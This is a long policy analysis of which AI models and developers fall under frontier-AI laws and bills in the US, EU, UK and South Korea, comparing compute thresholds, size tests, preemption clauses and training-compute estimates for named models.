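Anthropic proposed the opposite rule in a June 2026 policy framework. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework would cover a developer of very large models if *either* its annual AI revenue passed $500 million *or* its annual spending on AI research passed $1 billion. The table applies three size tests to companies that have each trained a model large enough to qualify. It gives three-year totals and assumes that they are spread evenly across the years and that the manufacturer earns almost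 nothing from AI.

| Company | Revenue | AI spending | FRONTIER Act | California | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no product | $0 | $6 billion | Lowest tier | Lower tier | Covered |
| Young company with early sales | $120 million | $1.5 billion | Large | Lower tier | Not covered |
| Manufacturer with a side project | $30 billion | $300 million | Lowest tier | Large | Not covered |
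| Fast-growing laboratory | $4 billion | $30 billion | Large | Large | Covered |
| Technology giant | $600 billion | $60 billion | Very large | Large | Covered |

The top tier also requires a developer to meet both the spending and revenue thresholds. The fast-growing laboratory spends three times the required amount but avoids the licensed verifier because its revenue is $1 billion too low.

The manufacturer benefits most from the move to a federal test. California counts revenue from every line of business, so the manufacturer's machinery sales make it a large frontier developer. The federal bill also counts that revenue, but its spending test keeps companies for which AI is a minor activity out of the higher tiers. This makes sense if spending shows how deeply a company is involved in frontier research, but less so if a single frontier model is dangerous whoever trains it. At the chip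 prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $112 million, so a company could pay for eight and still be under $1 billion if its other AI costs were small.

### Thresholds that can only go up

Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary "increase" the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation. It gives no power to reduce them.

The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and excludes those that don't. Relevant factors include improvements in algorithms and hardware, changes in the cost of training, and inflation. At least every two years, the Under Secretary must decide whether an increase is warranted and publish the reasons. An increase takes effect no sooner than 180 days after publication and applies only to obligations that arise from then on.

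The clause would fix a problem with Europe's 10^25 threshold, which ordinary models are crossing while the Commission considers an update. If hundreds of harmless models passed 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could raise the threshold to 10^27 without waiting for Congress. The clause would also give smaller developers some certainty. A company planning a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would know that no official could bring it under the Act later, and its investors could rely on that.

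But one of the factors, better algorithms, is often a reason to lower the threshold, because they let developers build equally dangerous models with less compute. An Under Secretary who followed the bill's criteria would then conclude that the threshold should fall, but could not lower it. The periodic review covers only whether to raise it, and the bill does not require the Under Secretary to tell Congress that it is too high.

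The spending test has the same weakness as SB 1047's cost floor, because it exempts more developers as computing gets cheaper. The Under Secretary could not reduce the $1 billion figure in response, or replace compute with another measure, such as performance on tests of dangerous capabilities.

A mistaken increase might be hard to undo. If the Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 and dangerous models then appeared at 3 × 10^26, the obvious remedy would be to repeal the regulation. Agencies can usually repeal their own rules, but a developer could argue that returning to 10^26 would lower a threshold that the statute allows the Under Secretary only to raise. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide that question without deferring to the agency.

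The clause would work best if Congress set the initial threshold clearly too low, so that it would likely only need to be raised. The bill instead starts at 10^26, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order, and unlike the EU's law, it does not allow the threshold to be lowered.

### Could states still regulate developers below the federal line?

Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The Office of Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have displaced state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the preemption in the bill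 they introduced has no end date.

The word "new" makes it unclear whether the existing laws would survive. A "new" obligation could be one that a state imposes after the federal Act, which would leave SB 53 and the others in place, or it could be any obligation that the federal Act does not contain. The second meaning fits better with the sponsors' summary and with the ban on *enforcing* as well as adopting state laws, but the text should be clearer.

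The scope clause also leaves open whether section 9 would protect a developer from state requirements when it has no federal duties. This would matter if, for example, California required developers to publish safety assessments for any model above 10^25 operations, because a developer with a model of 5 × 10^25 operations would have no federal duties.

The broad reading is that it would. Section 9 refers to "an AI model" throughout, without limiting the term to frontier models. It also defines a developer separately, as any entity that builds, trains or owns an AI model, and excludes only those that merely deploy one. If Congress had wanted to displace state law only for frontier developers, it could have used the term it had already defined.

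The narrow reading depends on the Act's definition of catastrophic risk as a risk from "a frontier developer's" handling of "a frontier model". Section 9's provisions on disclosure and auditing apply only to catastrophic risks. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, so under the Act's definition it can't pose a catastrophic risk, however dangerous it is. On this reading, California would be free to require the assessments.

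Courts normally apply a statute's own definitions, so the narrow reading seems stronger for disclosure and auditing. It is weaker for incident reporting, because section 9 covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without mentioning catastrophic risk. A state that required the developer of a mid-sized model to report the theft of its parameters would probably break federal law, even though the federal government would not require a report either. The developer could try to argue that a state disclosure requirement also breaks federal law, and a state might not want to spend years in court to settle the question.

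| State duty on the developer of a model of 5 × 10^25 operations | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an assessment of the model's most serious dangers | Allowed | Barred |
| Hire an outside auditor to check it | Allowed | Barred |
| Report the theft of the model's parameters to the state | Probably barred | Barred |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Allowed | Allowed |
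| Protect children who use the model | Allowed | Allowed |

The last two rows don't depend on which reading is right. Whistleblower protection is outside the three areas, and the bill expressly preserves laws that protect minors. It also preserves generally applicable laws and rules for businesses that use AI. State attorneys general could request federal reports and could sue developers that broke the federal rules, so states would still help with enforcement even where they could no longer set the duties.

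The choice of reading matters more if the thresholds rise. If the Under Secretary moved the compute line to 10^27, developers of models between 10^26 and 10^27 would lose their federal duties. On the narrow reading, states could then regulate those models, because they would no longer be frontier models. On the broad reading, only Congress could require the developers to publish anything about catastrophic dangers. The increase would also take the models outside the Secretary's emergency power.

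### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Anthropic turned its June framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. Politico reported this on 16 October, and Anthropic confirmed it the same day. According to Baker Botts, the draft would require covered developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, report major incidents and submit to regular outside evaluation. It would also override some state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting.

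The draft gives the government less power to stop a model than the FRONTIER Act does. Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model, according to a Reuters report published by CNA. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a temporary order first and defend it afterwards.

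The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic would have to obey the law it drafted. Anthropic also stopped access to two of its models on 12 June because of American export controls, and did not restore it until 1 July. A company in that position has an obvious reason to want a judge involved and other agencies excluded. But a court would also protect other developers from a politically motivated order, so Anthropic's interest in the proposal doesn't make it wrong.

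Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The blogger thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock as saying that the main weaknesses are the emergency power and rulemaking, which he described as almost nonexistent. If no rulemaking power covers the thresholds, only Congress could change them. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

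By 20 October, Anthropic had said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote that the company would clarify what states could still regulate. He defended the figures of 50 people and $1 billion by saying they came from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them.

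### Would a 10^25 threshold reach start-ups?

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the draft as too broad. In a post on 17 October, he asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier and warned that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) treated 10^25 FLOP as the draft's compute threshold, but that figure rests on Sacks's account. Baker Botts describes the June framework's models only as "very large".

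Sacks repeated the objection on 30 November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, roughly 100 times the proposed figure. Sacks argued that large laboratories could easily afford to comply while smaller developers could not, so a safety law would give established companies, including the one that wrote it, a competitive advantage.

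If 10^25 is the right figure and there is no size test, he has a strong case. Many start-ups can raise the roughly $11 million that a training run of that size costs, and Anthropic's draft would impose outside evaluations as well as paperwork.

A size test like the one in the June framework would resolve most of the objection. A start-up that spends $11 million on a model and has $20 million in AI revenue would be far below both of the framework's limits, so the compute threshold wouldn't affect it. Baker Botts says the draft puts the framework's ideas into legislative form, which suggests that the draft kept a size test, though the firm describes the test only as part of the framework. With a size test, a 10^25 threshold would mainly extend coverage to more of the large companies' own models, including smaller ones that the FRONTIER Act leaves out.

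Sacks's word "eventually" might still be accurate for successful start-ups, because a company that grew past $500 million in AI revenue would come under the law even if its models were 100 times smaller than the leading ones. Such a company would hardly be a struggling start-up, but whether the law should cover it depends on how dangerous models of that size are.

Cimino's reply addressed none of this. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces the four criticisms Cimino set out to answer: the override of state laws, the power to block models, the levels of harm, and the failure to update the proposal after the summer's incidents. None concerns the compute threshold. A possible compromise would combine the two bills, with a low starting threshold and the FRONTIER Act's power to raise it. An official could then exempt models that proved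 harmless, while dangerous mid-sized models would be covered from the start.

### The Senate draft and the end of the session

Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senator Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have drafted a third proposal. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care is a general obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A developer can't satisfy it simply by filing a document, so the duty's reach would depend heavily on the scope clause. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill as early as the following week, but The News International was still describing a draft in mid-October.

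H.R. 9925 was also still a bill at that point. An AFP report in The Straits Times noted that Congress had not passed any federal AI law and would not meet again until after the November elections. On 5 November, Baker Botts listed Anthropic's draft as one of several competing proposals before Congress.

Any bill that does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, as HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) reported in December. Three Democrats sponsored the FRONTIER Act, but the party has generally resisted overriding state AI laws, so section 9 may be the hardest part of the bill to keep.

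## The United Kingdom and South Korea: narrow duties for models mostly built abroad

Britain promised a law on frontier AI in 2024 but had not introduced one by late 2026. South Korea has had an AI law in force since January 2026, with safety duties for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. American and Chinese companies build most of the models that worry either government. A British or Korean definition therefore has to identify which models are advanced enough to cover and give the government some legal power over developers based abroad.

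### Britain's narrow bill

Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that month, which sets out the legislative programme, the new government said only that it would seek appropriate legislation for those developers, and it listed no AI bill.

Officials were nevertheless drafting one by September, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a position paper written with people from industry, universities and civil society. Press reports at the time said the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, into a more independent public body. The institute has since become the AI Security Institute (AISI).

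The obvious commitments to start from were those companies made in Seoul that May, which let each company judge whether its models are among the most advanced. A court imposing a penalty could not leave that judgement to the company, so a law making the commitments binding would still have needed a clause defining its scope.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in November 2024 that legislation would come within a year, but it did not. In inquiry evidence that the UK Parliament published in October 2025, a witness reported rumours that even the consultation had been delayed until 2026. The witness also said the government had described the bill's scope as "tomorrow's models, not today's", and the witness expected the bill to do little about systems such as ChatGPT.

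Delay changes which models a fixed compute threshold covers. No model was known to have used 10^26 operations when Labour took office, so a bill with that threshold would have covered only future models. By November 2026, if David Sacks's estimate is right, the leading models had used about ten times as much, so the same bill would have covered existing models as soon as it took effect. Ministers who still wanted to exclude existing models would have had to raise the threshold every time the bill was delayed.

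The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no frontier bill. Soon afterwards, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026). Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could surpass human control. He said the country lacked the power and data centres to build it, and copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual result is that the owners sue, and a developer can avoid a lawsuit by buying licences.

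Even if Narayan had been right about copyright, his argument applied only to models trained in Britain, so it offered no protection against a model trained in Texas and used in Leeds.

### Who would set the threshold

The Tony Blair Institute's paper called "frontier AI" a poorly defined term and used it only for continuity with the government's language. It advised ministers to define the term carefully but to keep technical thresholds out of the Act, leaving them to departments, regulators or expert bodies with enough money and skill to set them. It proposed that the first version of the law cover well-resourced developers of highly capable systems and exempt developers with few resources. The law would therefore apply only when both the developer's resources and the model's capabilities met a threshold, but the paper gave no figures for either.

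Delegation is more routine in Britain than in the United States. An Act can let a minister set the threshold by secondary legislation, which Parliament can usually approve or reject but not amend. Ministers could therefore update a British threshold as the technology changes, without a new Act. But MPs would vote on the bill without knowing whether it would cover five companies or fifty. They could limit that uncertainty by writing the purpose into the Act, for instance by requiring the minister to choose a threshold that identifies models posing serious risks to public safety.

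The paper opposed making AISI the regulator because AISI depends on developers' trust. Companies voluntarily let it test their models, and they might show it less if it could punish them for what it found. Contributors disagreed about whether Britain needed a new frontier regulator immediately or could give interim powers to ministers.

They argued for exempting small developers partly because the government lacked the resources to supervise such a widespread technology. They expected the exemption to become harder to maintain. They thought open release of model parameters had so far done more good than harm, but could become a problem as capabilities rose and training costs fell. A developer with little money could then publish a dangerous model and still fall outside the law.

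### Getting hold of a developer abroad

Developers can easily escape a duty that depends on where training happens. Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, partly for allegedly copying its photographs to train an image generator. Breese reports that by the time of the trial, Getty accepted that there was no evidence the training had taken place in the UK, and it dropped that claim.

The EU avoids this problem by regulating any company that puts a model on its market. In *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, which came out of an expert meeting at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) suggest that a British law could go further and apply to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country. This clause would be a backstop for emergencies. Britain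 would ordinarily accept credible assurances from foreign regulators, so developers would avoid a second set of tests and Britain would avoid the diplomatic difficulties of policing companies in California.

The government has since tried a third approach, based on who uses the model. On 19 October 2026 it tabled an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). According to Smith (2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*), a foreign developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, a British energy company used its model. The government could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and penalise it for refusing.

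These approaches give different answers for models built abroad:

| What brings the developer under British law | American model on sale in Britain | American model withheld from Britain, which someone abroad uses to attack a British hospital | Chinese open-weight model whose developer has no British office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model in Britain | No | No | No |
| Supplying it in Britain | Yes | No | Probably, if people in Britain can download it |
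| Substantial and foreseeable harm to Britain | If it is dangerous enough | If the developer could have foreseen the attack | If it is dangerous enough |
| Supplying a critical British service | If such a service uses it | No | If such a service builds on it |

The supplier approach does not depend on training compute or rank. The developers of two equally capable models could have different duties because an electricity network chose one of the models. The approach would also miss a dangerous model with no critical customers, even though a frontier law should cover it.

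How much the amendment changes depends on regulations that nobody has written yet. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced the government's plans on 12 October. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, saw no new regulatory power in them and no duty on developers. She told the trade site ITPro, for *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims. Smith reads the amendment, tabled a week later, much more broadly, but she also opposes it. Parliament has had trouble with the bill's scope elsewhere too. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed amendments to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* that would add AI products to the definition of a "relevant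 digital service", to find out whether it already included generative models.

Smith's main objection is that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose early access to them. She cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 percent in the EU, and she blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no frontier law, so other rules or commercial choices must explain its 7 percent. The EU's additional rules might explain at most roughly the four-percentage-point difference, and other differences between the two markets could account for some of that.

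Few British companies train models large enough to fall under a frontier law. Caputo and colleagues expected such a law to help British business, because foreign laboratories would bear most of the burden while British companies built products on safer models. This is the opposite of Sacks's worry about American start-ups.

It is easier to write a law that covers foreign developers than to enforce it against them. Britain can fine a company that earns money there or order it to suspend its British service, but it cannot easily collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no British assets, or recall model files that thousands of people have copied. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, describes most developers of the most advanced models as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That is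 fair for developers with no business in Britain but too pessimistic about companies that sell there, since EU law binds the same companies and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

### Calls for a wider law

Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer, has long wanted a law on AI in general. The 2023 text of his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill covers technology that perceives its environment through data, interprets data automatically in a way meant to approximate thought, and makes recommendations, predictions or decisions. It has no compute threshold or size test, so a bank's credit-scoring software could meet the definition as easily as a frontier model. The bill would place duties on businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it.

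In *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (2026), Holmes rejected the government's "wait and see" approach and called for a principles-based law across all sectors. His proposals, which he explained in *The urgent need for UK AI legislation now*, include stronger duties on transparency, labelling, auditing and the use of copyrighted work. Training compute is a poor guide to which systems need these duties, since a small image generator can copy an artist's work and a simple screening tool can reject job applicants unfairly. Holmes's private member's bill has not had government support, and such bills rarely become law without it.

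The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, took a similar position in September 2026. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it called for a single AI regulator and for duties that increase with risk throughout the supply chain. It found that existing law applies mainly when someone deploys AI, which leaves responsibility with users instead of designers. The committee also proposed prohibiting the development of very powerful systems, such as superintelligence, with the details to be settled after a public consultation, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* noted that a separate private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, appeared in Parliament at around the same time.

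The committee's proposal has an advantage over a frontier law when models come from abroad, because the hospitals and employers that use AI are in Britain. However, these users usually cannot fix the model. An employer can stop using a biased hiring tool, but only the developer can retrain the model underneath it. To cover the whole supply chain, a broad law still has to find a way to regulate foreign developers. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, also point out that one regulator may not know enough about fields as different as health care and legal services.

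The government's reply was due by 14 November. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed with no commitments.

Four days after that deadline, the Commons committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a regulator separate from AISI that could pause high-risk training, block a release or suspend a service. A British regulator could suspend a service in Britain on its own, but to pause a training run in Texas it would need the developer's cooperation, the American government's help or a credible threat to close the British market. The committee is also collecting evidence on a global convention, which Britain could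 promote when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, has said he will use that year to develop a global code on AI.

The report's summary also shows that British politicians still use the term "frontier AI" loosely. It says frontier AI differs from conventional tools because frontier AI "can serve many purposes", but that describes general-purpose AI. A bill based on that description would cover small chatbots. The summary then calls the most capable models "frontier", and a bill based on that usage would cover far fewer models. The committee identifies missing definitions of unacceptable harm as the first gap in British law, but a bill would also need to define the models it covers.

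### South Korea's three categories

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It sets separate duties for generative AI, high-impact AI and what officials call high-performance AI, according to Jie's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (2026). The table simplifies these duties and draws partly on the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026).

| Category | What brings a system into it | Main duties |
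|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | It produces content such as text, images or sound | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and make its output recognisable |
| High-impact AI | People use it where it could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights, as in health care or hiring | Protect users, provide human oversight, keep records and try to assess the effect on fundamental rights |
| High-performance AI | Its training took at least 10^26 operations | Manage risks throughout the system's life and report to the science ministry |

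The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* notes that a system can belong to several categories at once. A hospital assistant built on a very large language model could belong to all three, while a small program that only reads X-rays would belong to just the high-impact category. The Stimson Center describes the 10^26 figure as operations per second, but it is the total number of operations.

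The ministry took the American threshold into account when it chose 10^26. Llama 3.1 405B, which is well above the EU's threshold, therefore falls outside South Korea's high-performance category. Everything that Korean companies have built apparently does too. Schwab and colleagues surveyed only jurisdictions where no locally based developer had trained a model at California's threshold by 30 July 2026, and South Korea was among them. A threshold of 10^25 would have been more likely to affect Korean developers.

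South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and larger foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The US government's International Trade Administration, in *South Korea AI Basic Act*, tells American companies to check their compliance before they launch a product there. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and in December 2025 the ministry promised to suspend them temporarily, as Yoo reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (2025). The Act was the first national law to impose safety duties on frontier AI, though officials called it the first in the world. The EU's duties for its upper tier began five months earlier, and California's law took effect three weeks earlier.

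### Which systems meet the Korean threshold

The Act creates the safety duty but leaves the threshold to a presidential decree. If the decree contains no threshold, the duty applies to no one, and sources disagree about what the decree contains. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* says the version signed on 21 January left out the safety provisions announced during drafting. But a month earlier the ministry had said it would finalise the draft largely unchanged, the International Trade Administration lists large-scale advanced AI among the areas the new rules cover, and Schwab and colleagues record a numerical threshold for South Korea. The threshold is therefore probably in force, though a company with a model near it should read the Korean text.

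The models above the compute threshold are roughly those that California covers, starting with xAI's Grok-3 and including later flagship models from the largest American laboratories. If a system also had to use the most advanced technology of its day, Grok-3 would have stopped qualifying once newer models overtook it. If a system also had to pose a broad risk to life or basic rights, a developer could argue that its model did not qualify, and the category might be empty.

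South Korea also applies the threshold to systems, whereas California applies it to models. Suppose a Korean start-up builds a tutoring service on an American model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. The service arguably contains a system above the threshold. If the duty falls on whoever operates the system, the start-up would have to manage the risks of a model it cannot inspect. It makes more sense to put the duty on the American developer, which can inspect the model.

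### How twenty jurisdictions regulate models they did not build

Most governments in this position have written principles and guidance instead of binding duties. Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions in four areas: assessing serious risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting incidents. Sixteen of their twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on model developers to have their models evaluated. South Korea's duties on high-performance AI concern risk management, which Schwab and colleagues count separately from evaluation.

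Some of this caution may be sensible. Schwab and colleagues discuss policy researcher Anton Leicht's view that countries without a frontier developer had little chance of constraining frontier development and should concentrate on how people use AI. They also describe a disagreement about whether the EU's rules will protect people elsewhere. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but give full safety documents only to European customers, so a country without its own law might gain very little. But safety measures built into the model to meet EU rules may also benefit people in the UK and South Korea, because making a separate model for each market is expensive.

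Most binding instruments lack definitions because governments have placed duties mainly on businesses that use AI. Most of the existing definitions are in strategies and guidance, where a mistake has few consequences. Four in five of the public bodies involved received their mandates before general-purpose AI existed, and they mostly supervise the businesses that use it. A financial regulator can order a bank to test its chatbot without deciding whether the underlying model is general-purpose, but it would need a definition before it could order the model's developer to do the same.

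## Which models and developers each law catches, now and later

The table below applies four scope clauses to seven examples. The clauses come from the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act as the legislature first passed it, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, estimated the compute figures for Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Two examples are invented, a model that a large AI company distilled from its own flagship and a laboratory that has spent $6 billion on AI and sold nothing. Each cell shows whether the developer has duties because of that one model. Meta, for example, may have duties in California for newer models, but those duties would not extend to Llama 3.1 405B.

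| Example | Training compute (FLOP) | EU, ordinary tier | EU, upper tier | SB 53, basic duties | SB 53, heavier duties | RAISE as first passed | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | About 5 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, middle or top tier |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
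| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | About 9.7 × 10^24 | Covered | Cannot be known | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Mistral Large 4 | Depends on training tokens | Covered | Cannot be known | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Small model distilled from a flagship | 6 × 10^24 | Covered | Not covered unless designated | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
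| Laboratory with no revenue | 3 × 10^26 | Covered once it supplies the model in the EU | Covered once it supplies the model in the EU | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered, lowest tier |
| ESM3 (protein model) | 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### The surprising results

Grok 4 is probably above the American threshold, but the estimate of its training compute is weak. Epoch AI labels the estimate "speculative", which it defines as accurate to within a factor of 30, so the true figure could be as low as 1.7 × 10^25, well under the threshold. That is unlikely, because Epoch AI has a firmer estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for the earlier Grok-3, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any other model to date.

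Even so, not every duty applies to Grok 4 yet. xAI released it in July 2025, a few weeks before the EU's duties began, so xAI has until August 2027 to comply with them. California requires a transparency report only with a new or substantially modified model. Under the FRONTIER Act, xAI's tier would depend on whether the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies counts, which the bill's definition of an affiliate leaves unclear.

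Llama 3.1 405B is in the EU's stricter tier but outside all the American definitions because its compute falls between the EU and American thresholds. Meta could argue to the Commission that the model, released in 2024, is no longer among the most advanced.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, is the hardest model to classify. Epoch estimates that its training compute is 3 percent below the EU threshold, but the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way. If the model is below the threshold and its licence qualifies as open-source, DeepSeek has only two duties in Europe. If the model is above the threshold, DeepSeek has all ten duties in the Act's two tiers. Even the top of Epoch's range, 9.7 × 10^25, is just under the American threshold. Two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, score higher on Epoch's index of general capability,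 but Epoch gives no compute figure for either.

The original version of New York's RAISE Act has the only American definition that covers the distilled model. Its $100 million spending test would probably have excluded a start-up that distilled the model from another company's flagship. It is also the only American text that puts its full duties on the laboratory with no revenue, because it measured spending instead of revenue.

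ESM3 falls outside every column because it does one kind of work and was trained with little compute. Removing the generality requirement would not have changed much, since Epoch AI found no models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio or game-playing when it searched in mid-2025.

### How many tokens would Mistral Large 4 need?

Mistral Large 4 is a mixture-of-experts model with 49 billion active parameters. Rearranging the usual formula for training compute gives the amount of text that would take it to each threshold:

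tokens needed = threshold ÷ (6 × active parameters)

For the EU's upper tier: 10^25 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^13, or 34 trillion tokens

For the American laws: 10^26 ÷ (6 × 4.9 × 10^10) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14, or 340 trillion tokens

The American answer is clear. Meta used 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, and Mistral would have needed about 22 times as many.

Whether Mistral Large 4 crosses the European threshold depends on facts that only Mistral has. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier mixture-of-experts model with about 37 billion active parameters, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, according to *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025). With the same amount of text, Mistral Large 4 would have taken about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold. But one of the models in the Commission's guidelines was trained on 36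 trillion tokens. With that much text, Mistral Large 4 would have taken 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold by 6 percent, well within the 30 percent error that the guidelines allow.

The EU counts compute used for reinforcement learning and synthetic data as well as pretraining. If Mistral used 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining, it would reach the threshold after using another 5.6 × 10^24 on the other two.

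Mistral's older models may be in a stricter tier than its newer one. Epoch AI estimates that the first Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and Mistral Large 2 took 2.1 × 10^25, though it labels both estimates low-precision.

### Checking a company's place from outside

A developer can work out its own compute from its hardware records. *Thomson* (2026), a technical paper on a family of language models, shows the calculation for each stage of training:

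compute = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that training achieves. One stage used 16 chips for just under three hours at 30 percent utilisation, which comes to 1.15 × 10^20 FLOP. All the stages together took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the larger model, enough for the EU's ordinary tier. Even at full speed, the hardware could have done only 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP in that time, too little for the upper tier. The paper's estimate is about 2.2 times what it would have been with a uniform 30 percent, so the assumption about utilisation could determine whether a model near a threshold crosses it.

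Outsiders rarely have these records. If a developer publishes a model's parameter count and the size of its training set, anyone can estimate its training compute with the formula from the Mistral example. Developers of closed models usually publish neither. An August 2026 copy of Epoch AI's table of models has no compute figure for any closed model released that year, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

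For older closed models, Epoch AI fell back on estimating compute from benchmark scores, using the relationship between scores and compute in models whose compute was known. When Epoch tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which is above it. Epoch does not use the method for reasoning models, which now include most leading models, because they score better partly by doing more computing when they answer.

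Outsiders can conclude little about whether GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, is a frontier model under California law. Epoch AI speculatively estimates its training compute at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 is not a frontier model, even though Grok 4, which scores lower on Epoch's index, is one. But the estimate could be off by up to a factor of 30, so the true figure could be anywhere from 2.2 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

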